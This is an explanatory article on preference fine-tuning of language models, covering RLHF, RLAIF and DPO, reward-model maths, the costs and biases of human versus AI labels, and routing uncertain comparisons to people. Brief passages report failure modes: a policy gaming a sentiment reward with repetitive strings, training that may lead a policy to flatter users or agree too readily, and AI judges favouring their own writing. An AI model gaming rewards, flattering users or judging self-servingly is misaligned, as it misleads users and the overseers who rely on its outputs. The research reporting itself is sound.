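# Combining human and AI feedback to fine-tune language models, and what cheaper labels do for AI safety research

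## How preference fine-tuning works, and who supplies the labels

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. It comes after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text from trillions of words of web pages, books and code. A pretrained model does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, gave only Bush's name and his dates in office.

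At first people supplied all the judgments. Since late 2022 language models have supplied more and more of them, because they label faster and far more cheaply than people do.

### One comparison, from prompt to updated model

Lambert's (2026) talk *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* uses the example of a user who wants the moon landing explained to a six-year-old. Response A describes the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing in 1969. Response B describes people building a special rocket, and two astronauts who walk around on the moon and come home safely. A rater with the child in mind picks B. The prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice make a preference pair. The choice is the label, which is called human feedback if a person made it and AI feedback if a language model, known as an AI rater, made it.

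Both responses usually come from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the pretrained model to imitate example responses. The SFT loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token (word-piece) in the example, so reducing the loss makes the example more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, the OpenAI models whose recipe became standard. The team hired about 40 contractors to write examples and compare outputs, and its SFT set held about 13,000 prompts. After SFT, researchers call the model being trained the policy.

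One label settles one pair, but training needs a verdict on every new response that the policy produces. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the labels. They usually start from the SFT model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices, connects scores to labels:

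P(B preferred to A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives B a score of 2.4 and A a score of 1.4. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities the same, since only differences enter the formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

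To fit the scores, developers minimise this loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

When the reward model scores B 1 point above A, the loss is 0.31 if the label favours B and 1.31 if it favours A. A label for A also changes the score difference more, because the change is proportional to the probability the model gave to the response that wasn't chosen, which is 0.27 when the label favours B and 0.73 when it favours A. These changes balance when 73% of labels on similar pairs favour B, so the score gap comes to reflect how consistently raters choose. Random mistakes by raters shrink the gap, but a mistake that nearly all of them make reverses it, and the reward model then learns the mistake as if it were a preference. The loss is calculated the same way whether a person or a machine supplied the label.

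Developers can build an assumption about rater error into this step. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, even when the choice is obvious, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. An AI rater can also give a graded label. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained reward models on labels such as "60% for the first, 40% for the second", for which the best-fitting score difference is about 0.4.

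Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor between four and nine responses to rank. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, but these overlap heavily, so they hold much less information than 36 comparisons on separate prompts. When the team shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so the team processed all the pairs from one prompt together instead. The reward models also predicted people's choices imperfectly. In a test with the contractors split into five groups, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose labels they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time.

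In the next step, reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. The InstructGPT work used proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the algorithm. This step needs prompts but no labels; Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the labels come from people, and RLAIF when they come from an AI.

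The score alone is a poor target. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to score well on a stand-in model of positive sentiment and let it change freely. It produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which still averaged about +8 on the sentiment score. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

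reward for response y = r(y) − β · log(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here p(y) is the probability that the policy now gives to the response, p₀(y) is the probability that the SFT model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the policy has made a response ten times as probable as before, the penalty is 0.23. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give two reasons for the penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response, and it keeps the responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful.

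### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result about the penalised reward above. The policy that maximises it on average has a simple form:

p(y) = p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The best policy is the starting model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Z is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z in practice, since it runs over every possible response. But the formula can run backwards, from policy to reward:

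r(y) = β · log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + β · log Z

Z depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference of their rewards. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can report:

DPO loss = −log σ(β · log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − β · log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)))

When training begins, the policy equals the starting model, so both logarithms are zero and the implied preference is 50%. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the moon story for children and halved that of the encyclopedic one. The implied preference for the first is still only 53%. To reach 73%, the ratio of the first probability to the second must grow about 22,000-fold from its starting value. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so spread over 200 tokens this is a shift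 of only about 5% per token. Every update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

In the DPO paper's tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. Lambert, who has built several models with DPO, rates it slightly lower, estimating that it achieves 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost. DPO in this form learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas a reward model can score responses generated after the raters have finished, so the same labels can be more useful under one method than the other.

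### From robot backflips to AI raters

Christiano and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots rather than language. They asked contractors which of two video clips, each a second or two long, showed the better behaviour. Each answer took three to five seconds. About an hour of these answers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a handwritten reward function. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment, and a reward function learned from their answers covered the rest.

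Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2019. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used it to train models to summarize Reddit posts, with 64,832 human comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated examples. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to the open-ended requests of OpenAI's customers with InstructGPT. Raters preferred the output of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences they trained on came from a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

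*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced AI feedback to preference fine-tuning in December 2022. It kept human labels for helpfulness but had a model judge harmlessness using a short list of written principles. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes RLAIF as replacing the human probability of preferring one response in the formula above with an AI rater's probability. The result then depends on how closely the two probabilities match and how any mismatch affects the trained policy.

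Preference fine-tuning is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer instead of a rater. They still use preference data for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or how well an explanation suits a child. By Lambert's rough figures, the preference data in well-documented recipes grew from about 100,000 items for InstructGPT to about a million for Tülu 3 in 2024.

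### Where an AI can stand in for a person

For InstructGPT, contractors wrote the first prompts as well as labelling data, because customers of the earlier GPT-3 seldom sent that model instructions. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, an undated course lecture, models now write prompts from a few seed examples. They also write most of the example responses for SFT, where he thinks they have largely overtaken human writers. He calls the picture for preference labels mixed, because academic studies find AI labels about as good as human ones, while the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

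Labelling is simple to automate. Lee and colleagues gave an AI rater a text and two candidate responses, asked which was better, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". The order of the responses affected the ratings, especially with small raters, so they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

A model can also help by critiquing responses. Bai and colleagues had a model point out what was harmful in its own response and then rewrite the response, and they used the rewritten responses for SFT. Critiques can also help human raters, and Bai and colleagues suggest in the same paper that people and AI systems might supervise better together than either could alone.

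An AI can also score responses while the policy is training, with no separate reward model. Lee and colleagues asked a model to rate each new response from 1 to 10, averaged the possible ratings weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and used the result as the reward. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of the SFT model 74% of the time. This method avoids the problem of a reward model becoming less accurate as the policy's responses diverge from those the reward model was trained on. However, the AI rater must score every response the policy generates during training, so the number of labels is no longer fixed.

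### Replacing the label or the whole example

Studies of AI feedback often use an AI to label responses and also change where the responses come from, by having a strong model write them. Developers can judge how useful the AI labels are only from studies that change the labels and keep the responses the same.

Lee and colleagues took existing response pairs with human labels, had a model relabel them, and trained a separate reward model on each set of labels. Evaluators preferred the policy trained with AI labels (RLAIF) to the supervised fine-tuned model 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. They preferred the policy trained with human labels (RLHF) to the same model 73% and 64% of the time, and the differences between the two policies were not statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses were harmless, compared with 76% of the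 RLHF policy's. The policies were small and the tasks were ordinary chat tasks of 2023, so these results are weak evidence about material that raters find hard to judge.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, showed how much it can matter which model writes the training responses. Common open recipes of the time used GPT-3.5 to write the SFT examples and the stronger GPT-4 to label the preference pairs. Adding the GPT-4 labels raised win rates (the share of comparisons in which an evaluation judge preferred the model's response to a reference response), often by more than ten percentage points. But when the team dropped the labels and had GPT-4 write the SFT examples instead, the results matched or beat those of the full recipe for every base model they tried. Much of the apparent gain from AI feedback had therefore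 come from compensating for SFT examples written by a weaker model.

Their setup, if anything, favoured the AI labels, since the same model served as rater and evaluation judge. They also warn against applying the finding to human feedback. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write one, but a language model can need more compute for the comparison because it has to read both answers first.

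A preference pair can be useful for training even when both responses are weak. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports experiments with such pairs, in which one response was deliberately made better than the other, so no rater had to choose between them. In one experiment, the responses differed in how many bold-headed sections they contained. DPO on these pairs led a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to write more sections, even when each response on its own was a poor example to copy. SFT trains a model to imitate the chosen response, whereas preference training can move the model further in the direction in which the chosen response differs from the rejected one.

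A developer with a fixed budget can also combine human and AI labels, but how to do so is an open practical problem. Simply pooling them may not help. Lee and colleagues trained on both and saw no improvement over human feedback alone, though they thought other arrangements might do better. Alternatives include sending people only certain comparisons, using a few human labels to correct many AI ones, and choosing more carefully what to ask.

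Christiano and colleagues wanted cheaper human oversight partly because they worried about AI systems pursuing objectives that differ from people's own. Bai and colleagues hoped that AI help would let people supervise systems whose abilities match or exceed theirs, provided that the supervising model keeps pace and stays aligned itself, but they warned that automation could obscure how decisions get made. Label efficiency, the improvement gained per label or per dollar of labelling, might help AI safety research pursue these aims, or it might only lower the cost of training that companies would have done anyway.

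## What human and AI labels cost, and how far each can be trusted

A preference pair costs about a dollar with a human label and a cent or two with an AI label, according to recent estimates. Whether AI labels are better value depends on how many mistakes they contain, and on whether those mistakes are random or shared by most raters.

### Measuring a rater's reliability

The easiest way to check a rater is to ask it the same question more than once. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen-3-32B vote 32 times on each pair, with the responses in shuffled order. On average, 91.9% of the votes matched the majority for helpfulness and 88.1% for summaries. That suggests little random noise, but it doesn't show that the majority was right. Extra votes also don't always help. When Lee and colleagues sampled 16 written rationales per pair from their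 AI rater and averaged the verdicts, agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to between 76.2% and 72.8%, with larger drops when they allowed more randomness. They suspect that the sampled rationales were worse than the single most probable one.

AI raters can also favour a response because of its position. Lee and colleagues showed three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model pairs of responses in both orders and counted how often each model picked the same position both times. The largest did so on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. Choosing at random each time would give 50%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always favoured the first position, and the two smaller ones the second. Averaging the two orders keeps this bias out of the label, but it leaves such a pair close to a tie, so the developer has paid for two readings and learned little about which response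 is better.

Neither check shows whether a label is right, so researchers also compare labels with gold labels, which somebody has checked carefully enough to treat as correct. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, built its gold set from pairs on which all three human annotators made the same choice. AI judges agreed with that set between 76% and 98% of the time, depending on the set-up. These figures probably overstate the judges' accuracy, because pairs that annotators agree on unanimously tend to be easy. Across the benchmark's ordinary annotations, people agreed with one another 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness.

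Percentages like these also include agreement by luck. Two raters who toss coins agree on half of all pairs, and two who both usually favour the same side agree more often still. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if they chose independently, with each picking each side as often as they actually did overall. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

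The correction can reverse a ranking. In Banerjee and colleagues' tests, two people agreed on 80% of helpfulness comparisons, with a kappa of 0.58. Two AI evaluation judges agreed on 84%, with a kappa of only 0.44. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement behind each pair of figures:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − κ) / (1 − κ)

| | Two people | Two AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 80% | 84% |
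| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Implied chance agreement | 52% | 71% |
| Points gained over chance | 28 of a possible 48 | 13 of a possible 29 |

The judges would have agreed on about 71% of comparisons without responding to the same qualities in any individual response. A shared lean of roughly 83 to 17 towards one side is enough to produce that, since 0.83² + 0.17² is about 0.72. The people's figure needs a lean of only 61 to 39. Each comparison set a trained model's response against a reference response, and the best of the trained models won more than 80% of the time, so a lopsided set of verdicts is what one would expect. (The judges' figures are averages over five models, so the calculation is approximate.)

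A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that the judges were worse than the people. When one side wins most of the comparisons, chance agreement is high, so even good raters get a lower kappa. These kappas are also less safe to compare because they come from different sets of comparisons. The people labelled 50 pairs, so their 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, while the judges labelled 2,048 pairs for each of the five models. Both people were also authors on the paper.

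The same two people agreed on only 60% of the summaries, with a kappa of 0.21. The main evaluation judge agreed with one of them on 78% of the summaries and with the other on 66%. When people disagree this much, no rater can match all of them, and a rater's agreement with humans depends heavily on which humans the developer asked.

### What sways human raters

Human labels often serve as the standard for judging AI labels, but people make systematic mistakes too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score responses for overall quality and another to mark specific errors in them. They fitted a regression to see which errors lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less.

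The team then tested whether confident writing makes errors harder to notice. They instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously, hid the instruction from the crowdworkers, and checked a subset of 300 responses themselves. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 2.2% of the assertive responses and 7.1% of the cautious ones, while the team found errors in 24.6% and 12.5%. Crowdworkers therefore reported errors about a third as often in the assertive responses, even though the team found them there about twice as often. The subset holds only about 60 responses in each style, so the exact rates are rough, but the gap is large. Across all the responses, ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. Crowdworkers also preferred longer responses, up to the length at which repetition set in.

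Lack of time may be part of the explanation. Hosking and colleagues paid workers £0.30 to give a pair of responses overall scores and £0.60 to mark the errors in a pair, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour. At that rate, the typical worker spent less than a minute and a half on overall scores, and less than three minutes checking both responses for at least seven kinds of error, with instructions to look up facts. Few people can verify a page of claims that quickly, so workers are likely to judge a response by how it sounds.

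Crowdworkers' judgment of one quality also affected their ratings of others. As an attention check, the team sometimes showed them a response to a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though a mismatched prompt doesn't affect either quality.

Hiring more crowdworkers does little about this because they share the error, and the study already combined several people's marks on each response. A reward model trained on such labels learns to score confident responses higher, and the trained policy may then flatter users or agree with them too readily. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and well-rewarded annotators instead of a general crowd, which raises the price of a human label.

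### What sways AI raters

Most measurements of AI bias come from research on evaluation judges, which do the same task as AI raters: choosing between responses. The order of the responses has little effect on good recent models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found an average position bias of 0.020 for three Anthropic models and 0.004 for Kimi K2.5, where zero means order made no difference. Accuracy varied far more. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons, kappa was 0.309 for GPT-4o, 0.606 for GPT-5.4 and 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. Choosing an accurate rater therefore matters more than correcting for position bias.

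The evidence on length bias is mixed. All 21 judges showed a length bias below 0.011, though the paper used only one rubric and one way of measuring length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its models preferred longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. In tests that included padding a response with filler and cutting a response short, Claude and GPT-4o penalised the filler but still rewarded completeness, whereas Llama and two Gemini models favoured length regardless of content. A preference for longer responses is a bias only if the extra text adds nothing, so a useful test has to distinguish filler from useful content.

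AI judges also tend to favour their own writing. A strong model may rate its own responses highly because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own responses with gold judgments of those responses, and counts only the difference as bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) similarly compares judges' rankings of medical answers with those of a panel of outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did, and the bias extended to answers from other models in the same family.

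Hiding the author's name did not remove the bias in the medical study. Showing the names reduced it by about 8%, so the judges were apparently responding to the writing itself. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) attributes a bias to the authorship labels themselves, so names may matter more on other tasks. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persisted even with detailed rubrics and was stronger when a judge recognised a response as its own. On medical and coding benchmarks, the bias also grew with the length of the response, perhaps because longer responses are harder to evaluate.

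Self-preference does the most damage when an AI rater compares a response from its own model family with one from another source. It also distorts the final evaluation if the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. Using different model families for writing, labelling and evaluating reduces the risk, and developers can measure the remaining bias with a gold set drawn from their own prompts.

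### Comparing equal numbers of labels

Human and AI labels are both biased, so a practical way to compare them is to compare the policies they train. Lee and colleagues trained policies on the same response pairs, using AI labels for RLAIF and human labels for RLHF. In direct comparisons, evaluators chose the RLAIF policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, so the two methods performed about equally.

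Both policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised fine-tuned model, and the human evaluators preferred longer summaries. To correct for this, the team fitted a model that predicts a win from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, and used it to estimate win rates at equal lengths. The win rate against the supervised model fell from 71% to 59% for the RLAIF policy and from 73% to 61% for the RLHF policy. Length had accounted for more than half of each policy's margin above 50%, but the two policies still performed about equally well after the correction.

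The reward models trained on human feedback predicted held-out human labels more accurately than those trained on AI feedback, at 79.3% versus 74.2% for summaries and 76.0% versus 67.8% for helpful dialogue. Yet there was no visible difference in how people rated the policies trained with them.

The choice of AI rater affects the trained policy less than the raters' agreement with humans would suggest. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with human labels on 62.7% of summary pairs, against 78.0% for the largest. Yet people preferred the policy trained on the smallest model's labels to the supervised model 68% of the time, not significantly below the 71% for the policy trained on the largest model's labels. A reward model is trained on tens of thousands of labels, so the random part of the rater's error tends to cancel out.

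In another test, though, a better prompt raised the large rater's agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%, and people preferred the resulting policy 59% of the time. Yet the reward model from that prompt was less accurate on held-out human labels than the other one, at 74.2% against 77.9%. The test compared only two policies, so the result is suggestive at most, but it is a reason not to choose a label source by agreement score alone.

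Lee and colleagues note that their AI rater agreed with human annotators 78% of the time, which compares well with the 73–77% agreement between people on the same dataset. The comparison may favour the AI rater, because for summaries the team tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident.

They also estimated the price of each kind of label. The AI rated each pair twice, once for each order of the two responses, using about 830 tokens of input and 61 of output each time. This came to $0.06 per label at GPT-4's 2023 prices. A human label required reading 304 words at about $0.11 per 50 words, or $0.67. The estimate leaves out the cost of recruiting and training people and of setting up the AI rater, but it implies that when a study compares equal numbers of human and AI labels, the human labels cost about eleven times as much.

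### Comparing equal amounts of money

Banerjee and colleagues ran the comparison at equal cost. They trained three base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on helpful dialogue and on summarizing Reddit posts. They used SFT on the chosen responses, then DPO on the full pairs. The human-labeled pairs came from existing datasets, mainly HelpSteer3 for helpfulness and the OpenAI comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues for summaries.

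To make the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family took on a random persona, wrote the user's side of a conversation or a Reddit-style post, and then wrote two candidate responses. Qwen-3-32B used its 32 votes to choose between them. After filtering, about 105,000 helpfulness pairs and 110,000 summary pairs remained.

At $1.30 per human pair, $1,000 buys about 769 pairs. The same money buys about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs at $0.0102 each, or about 51,500 synthetic summary pairs at $0.0194 each.

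| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Neither price is fixed. The $1.30 comes from a 2022 red-teaming project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 conversations in which they tried to provoke harmful responses, so it covers more work than labeling. The top tier of 10,000 pairs would cost $6,700 at Lee and colleagues' price of $0.67 per pair. Banerjee and colleagues checked prices from $1.00 to $1.60, and the order of the results didn't change.

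Labelling accounts for almost the whole cost of synthetic data. Writing the helpfulness data cost about $16 and judging it about $1,053, because each pair needed 32 votes. Two votes, one in each order, would have brought the price per pair below a tenth of a cent but made the labels noisier. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) paid $0.0011 per preference pair for GPT-4o labels in *Balancing the Budget*.

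Most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending for helpfulness and within the first $100 for summaries. On helpfulness, Llama and Qwen then levelled off, and Olmo got worse. At the $1,000 tier, Olmo's win rate dropped from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

By contrast, models trained on human data from HelpSteer3 stayed near their untrained baselines at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, they beat the best synthetic-data result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summaries, human data never caught up with synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

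Small amounts of human data could make a model worse. Qwen won 41% of summary comparisons before any training and only 20% after training on 230 human pairs. It needed about 6,000 pairs, or $7,800, to return to 41%, and reached 53% with 12,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset disrupts a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. Olmo and Llama had almost none of this skill before training, so there was little to disrupt.

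Splitting the budget between human and synthetic pairs did not combine their strengths. A human pair costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, so even spending 90% of the budget on human pairs buys 14 synthetic pairs for every human one. The team therefore tested human/synthetic splits from 95/5 to 99/1 within a budget of $13,000. For helpfulness, the 95/5 split buys 9,500 human pairs and about 64,000 synthetic ones, and the 99/1 split buys 9,900 and about 12,700.

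Almost every mixture of human and synthetic data did worse than the better of the two alone. On summaries, Llama models trained on mixtures scored between 52% and 56%, below those trained on only human or only synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that mixing dilutes the better source, but dilution alone should produce a score between those of the two sources, so the two kinds of data may have had conflicting effects on the model.

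This is evidence against pooling data in proportion to spending, but it doesn't show whether human labels aimed at particular weaknesses would do better. In other language tasks, *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) found that adding 200 human examples usually worked as well as adding at least ten times as many synthetic ones.

The worst results came from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from Reddit votes. It treats a comment as preferred if that comment scored higher than an earlier one on the same post. Every model trained on this data did worse than its untrained baseline. Restricting the data to four question-and-answer forums, keeping one pair of comments per post and requiring a clear margin in votes did not bring the results up to those from the other sources.

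Reddit votes depend on humor, visibility and community norms as well as helpfulness, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's responses. Lee and colleagues had tried the same dataset and found no meaningful gain from either human or AI labels after correcting for length. Relabelling the pairs didn't make them useful, so the responses themselves are probably part of the problem.

### How much of the result is due to the labels

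*Human or Synthetic?* compares two ways of buying a dataset, which differ in their prompts and responses as well as in who labeled them. Having Qwen-3-32B relabel the human pairs would have isolated the value of its judgments, but the experiment did not include this test.

The SFT stage makes this more serious because the models first imitated the chosen responses. For $1,000, the synthetic data provided about 98,000 examples of assistant-style writing, compared with 769 in the human data. Sharma and colleagues had shown, with GPT-4, that the source of the SFT examples can explain much of an apparent gain from AI feedback. Some of the advantage that Banerjee and colleagues measured may therefore be unrelated to who labelled the pairs.

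The helpfulness test also suited the synthetic data, because the test prompts came from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The generator saw a sample conversation from that dataset as a format guide, and the team filtered its output to match the dataset's lengths, at an average of 180 tokens. HelpSteer3 examples average 1,052 tokens, so the models trained on human data had to generalize to a different kind of conversation. For summaries, both data sources matched the test.

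An AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, picked the winners. It comes from a different model family than the generator and the rater, which limits self-preference. It agreed with the two authors roughly as often as they agreed with each other. But for summaries, the authors agreed with each other barely more often than chance, so matching that rate is a low standard.

A further doubt is that the judge was instructed to put format and conciseness first, and to let a shorter, well-formatted summary win even if it covered somewhat less. Synthetic-trained models averaged 92 tokens per summary, and human-trained ones 213. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the shorter responses count against length as an explanation. That would hold if the judge favored long responses, but this one was instructed to favor short ones. Brevity can't fully explain the result either, since the mixed models wrote the shortest summaries,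 at 37 tokens, and still did worse.

The early plateau may be due more to this pipeline than to AI feedback itself. One 8-billion-parameter model wrote every prompt and response, and one model labelled them, so later pairs probably repeated much of the information in earlier ones. Banerjee and colleagues accept that a stronger generator might raise the plateau or change the cost of reaching it. They also trained only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

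The finding about small budgets seems the most reliable. Because the prices differ a hundredfold, synthetic data would still be ahead at a few hundred dollars even if either estimate were far off. The finding about which source is better for large budgets rests on one judge, two tasks and human datasets collected for other purposes. It would be risky to apply it to medicine or law, where Lee and colleagues think trained human experts should remain the standard.

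### Buying examples or comparisons

A developer also has to decide how to split a budget between preference pairs and SFT examples. Raghavendra and colleagues studied this split in more than 1,000 training runs, using totals of 100 to 20,000 training examples and four tasks: summaries, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and varied the share of SFT examples from none to all, with the rest of the data used for DPO.

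With fewer than about 1,000 items, using them all for SFT worked best. With more items, the best share of preference data rose, often to about three quarters. On three of the tasks, 5,000 items with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 items with three quarters used for SFT.

Skipping SFT hurt results, most clearly in mathematics. The untrained base model often answered a problem with a single word or phrase, even when the prompt asked for numbered steps. DPO penalises the policy for moving far from its starting model, which made it hard to teach a format that the starting model seldom used, and even 10,000 preference pairs were not enough. Weakening the penalty helped a little, which fits this explanation. Spending under 10% of the budget on SFT first taught the model the format and improved results on analytical benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by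 15 to 20%.

The best split between SFT examples and preference pairs also depends on their prices. With GPT-4o, an SFT example cost Raghavendra and colleagues $0.0023, about twice as much as a preference pair. For human work, they cite $0.50 to $1.00 per example and Lee and colleagues' figure of $0.67 per comparison, so an example costs about the same as a comparison or somewhat more. At the GPT-4o prices, the 5,000 items compared above cost about $7 and the 20,000 about $40. At human prices, assuming $0.75 per example, they cost about $3,450 and $14,600. When the team simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5, preference data was still the better purchase after some initial SFT, unless the budget was small or examples were much cheaper than comparisons.

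These results cover models under 10 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged the summaries and the helpful dialogue. They still help explain why human data did poorly in *Human or Synthetic?* at budgets of $1,000 and below. Every human dataset at those budgets had fewer than 800 pairs, the range where Raghavendra and colleagues found preference training least worthwhile. Banerjee and colleagues also used the same prompts for SFT and DPO, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues used different prompts for each because reuse had hurt performance in early trials. A developer with only $1,000 for human work might therefore get more from several hundred well-written examples than from the same number of comparisons.

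## Sending people the comparisons the AI rater is unsure of

Lee et al. and Banerjee et al. both pooled human and AI labels without regard to how reliably the AI rater could judge each comparison, and neither team gained much. With routing, the AI rater labels the comparisons it can judge reliably, and people label the rest.

The developer has to tell the two kinds apart before paying anyone. A common way is to run the AI rater many times on the same comparison and count the votes. The majority verdict becomes the AI label, and the share of votes behind it becomes the confidence. Above a chosen threshold the developer accepts the AI label, and at or below it a person decides. With a threshold of 0.62, a comparison that splits the votes 30 to 3 has a confidence of 0.91 and keeps its AI label. One that splits them 19 to 14 has a confidence of 0.58 and goes to a person. The accuracy of the combined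 labels is then:

combined accuracy = AI accuracy overall + share routed × (human accuracy on routed items − AI accuracy on routed items)

Sending people these comparisons improves accuracy only if two conditions hold. First, the AI rater's confidence has to be calibrated, so that verdicts with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time and verdicts with 60% confidence about 60% of the time. A rater that is overconfident by a consistent amount is still usable with a higher threshold, as long as its accuracy falls when its confidence does. Second, people have to be more accurate than the AI rater on the comparisons they receive. They can be less accurate overall and still improve the result, because their accuracy on other comparisons doesn't affect it. But comparisons that confuse a model often confuse people too, and if both do equally badly on them, the human labels add nothing.

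### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested routing on fact-checking, where a label can be plainly right or wrong. They took 1,918 sentences from responses that Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the gold label.

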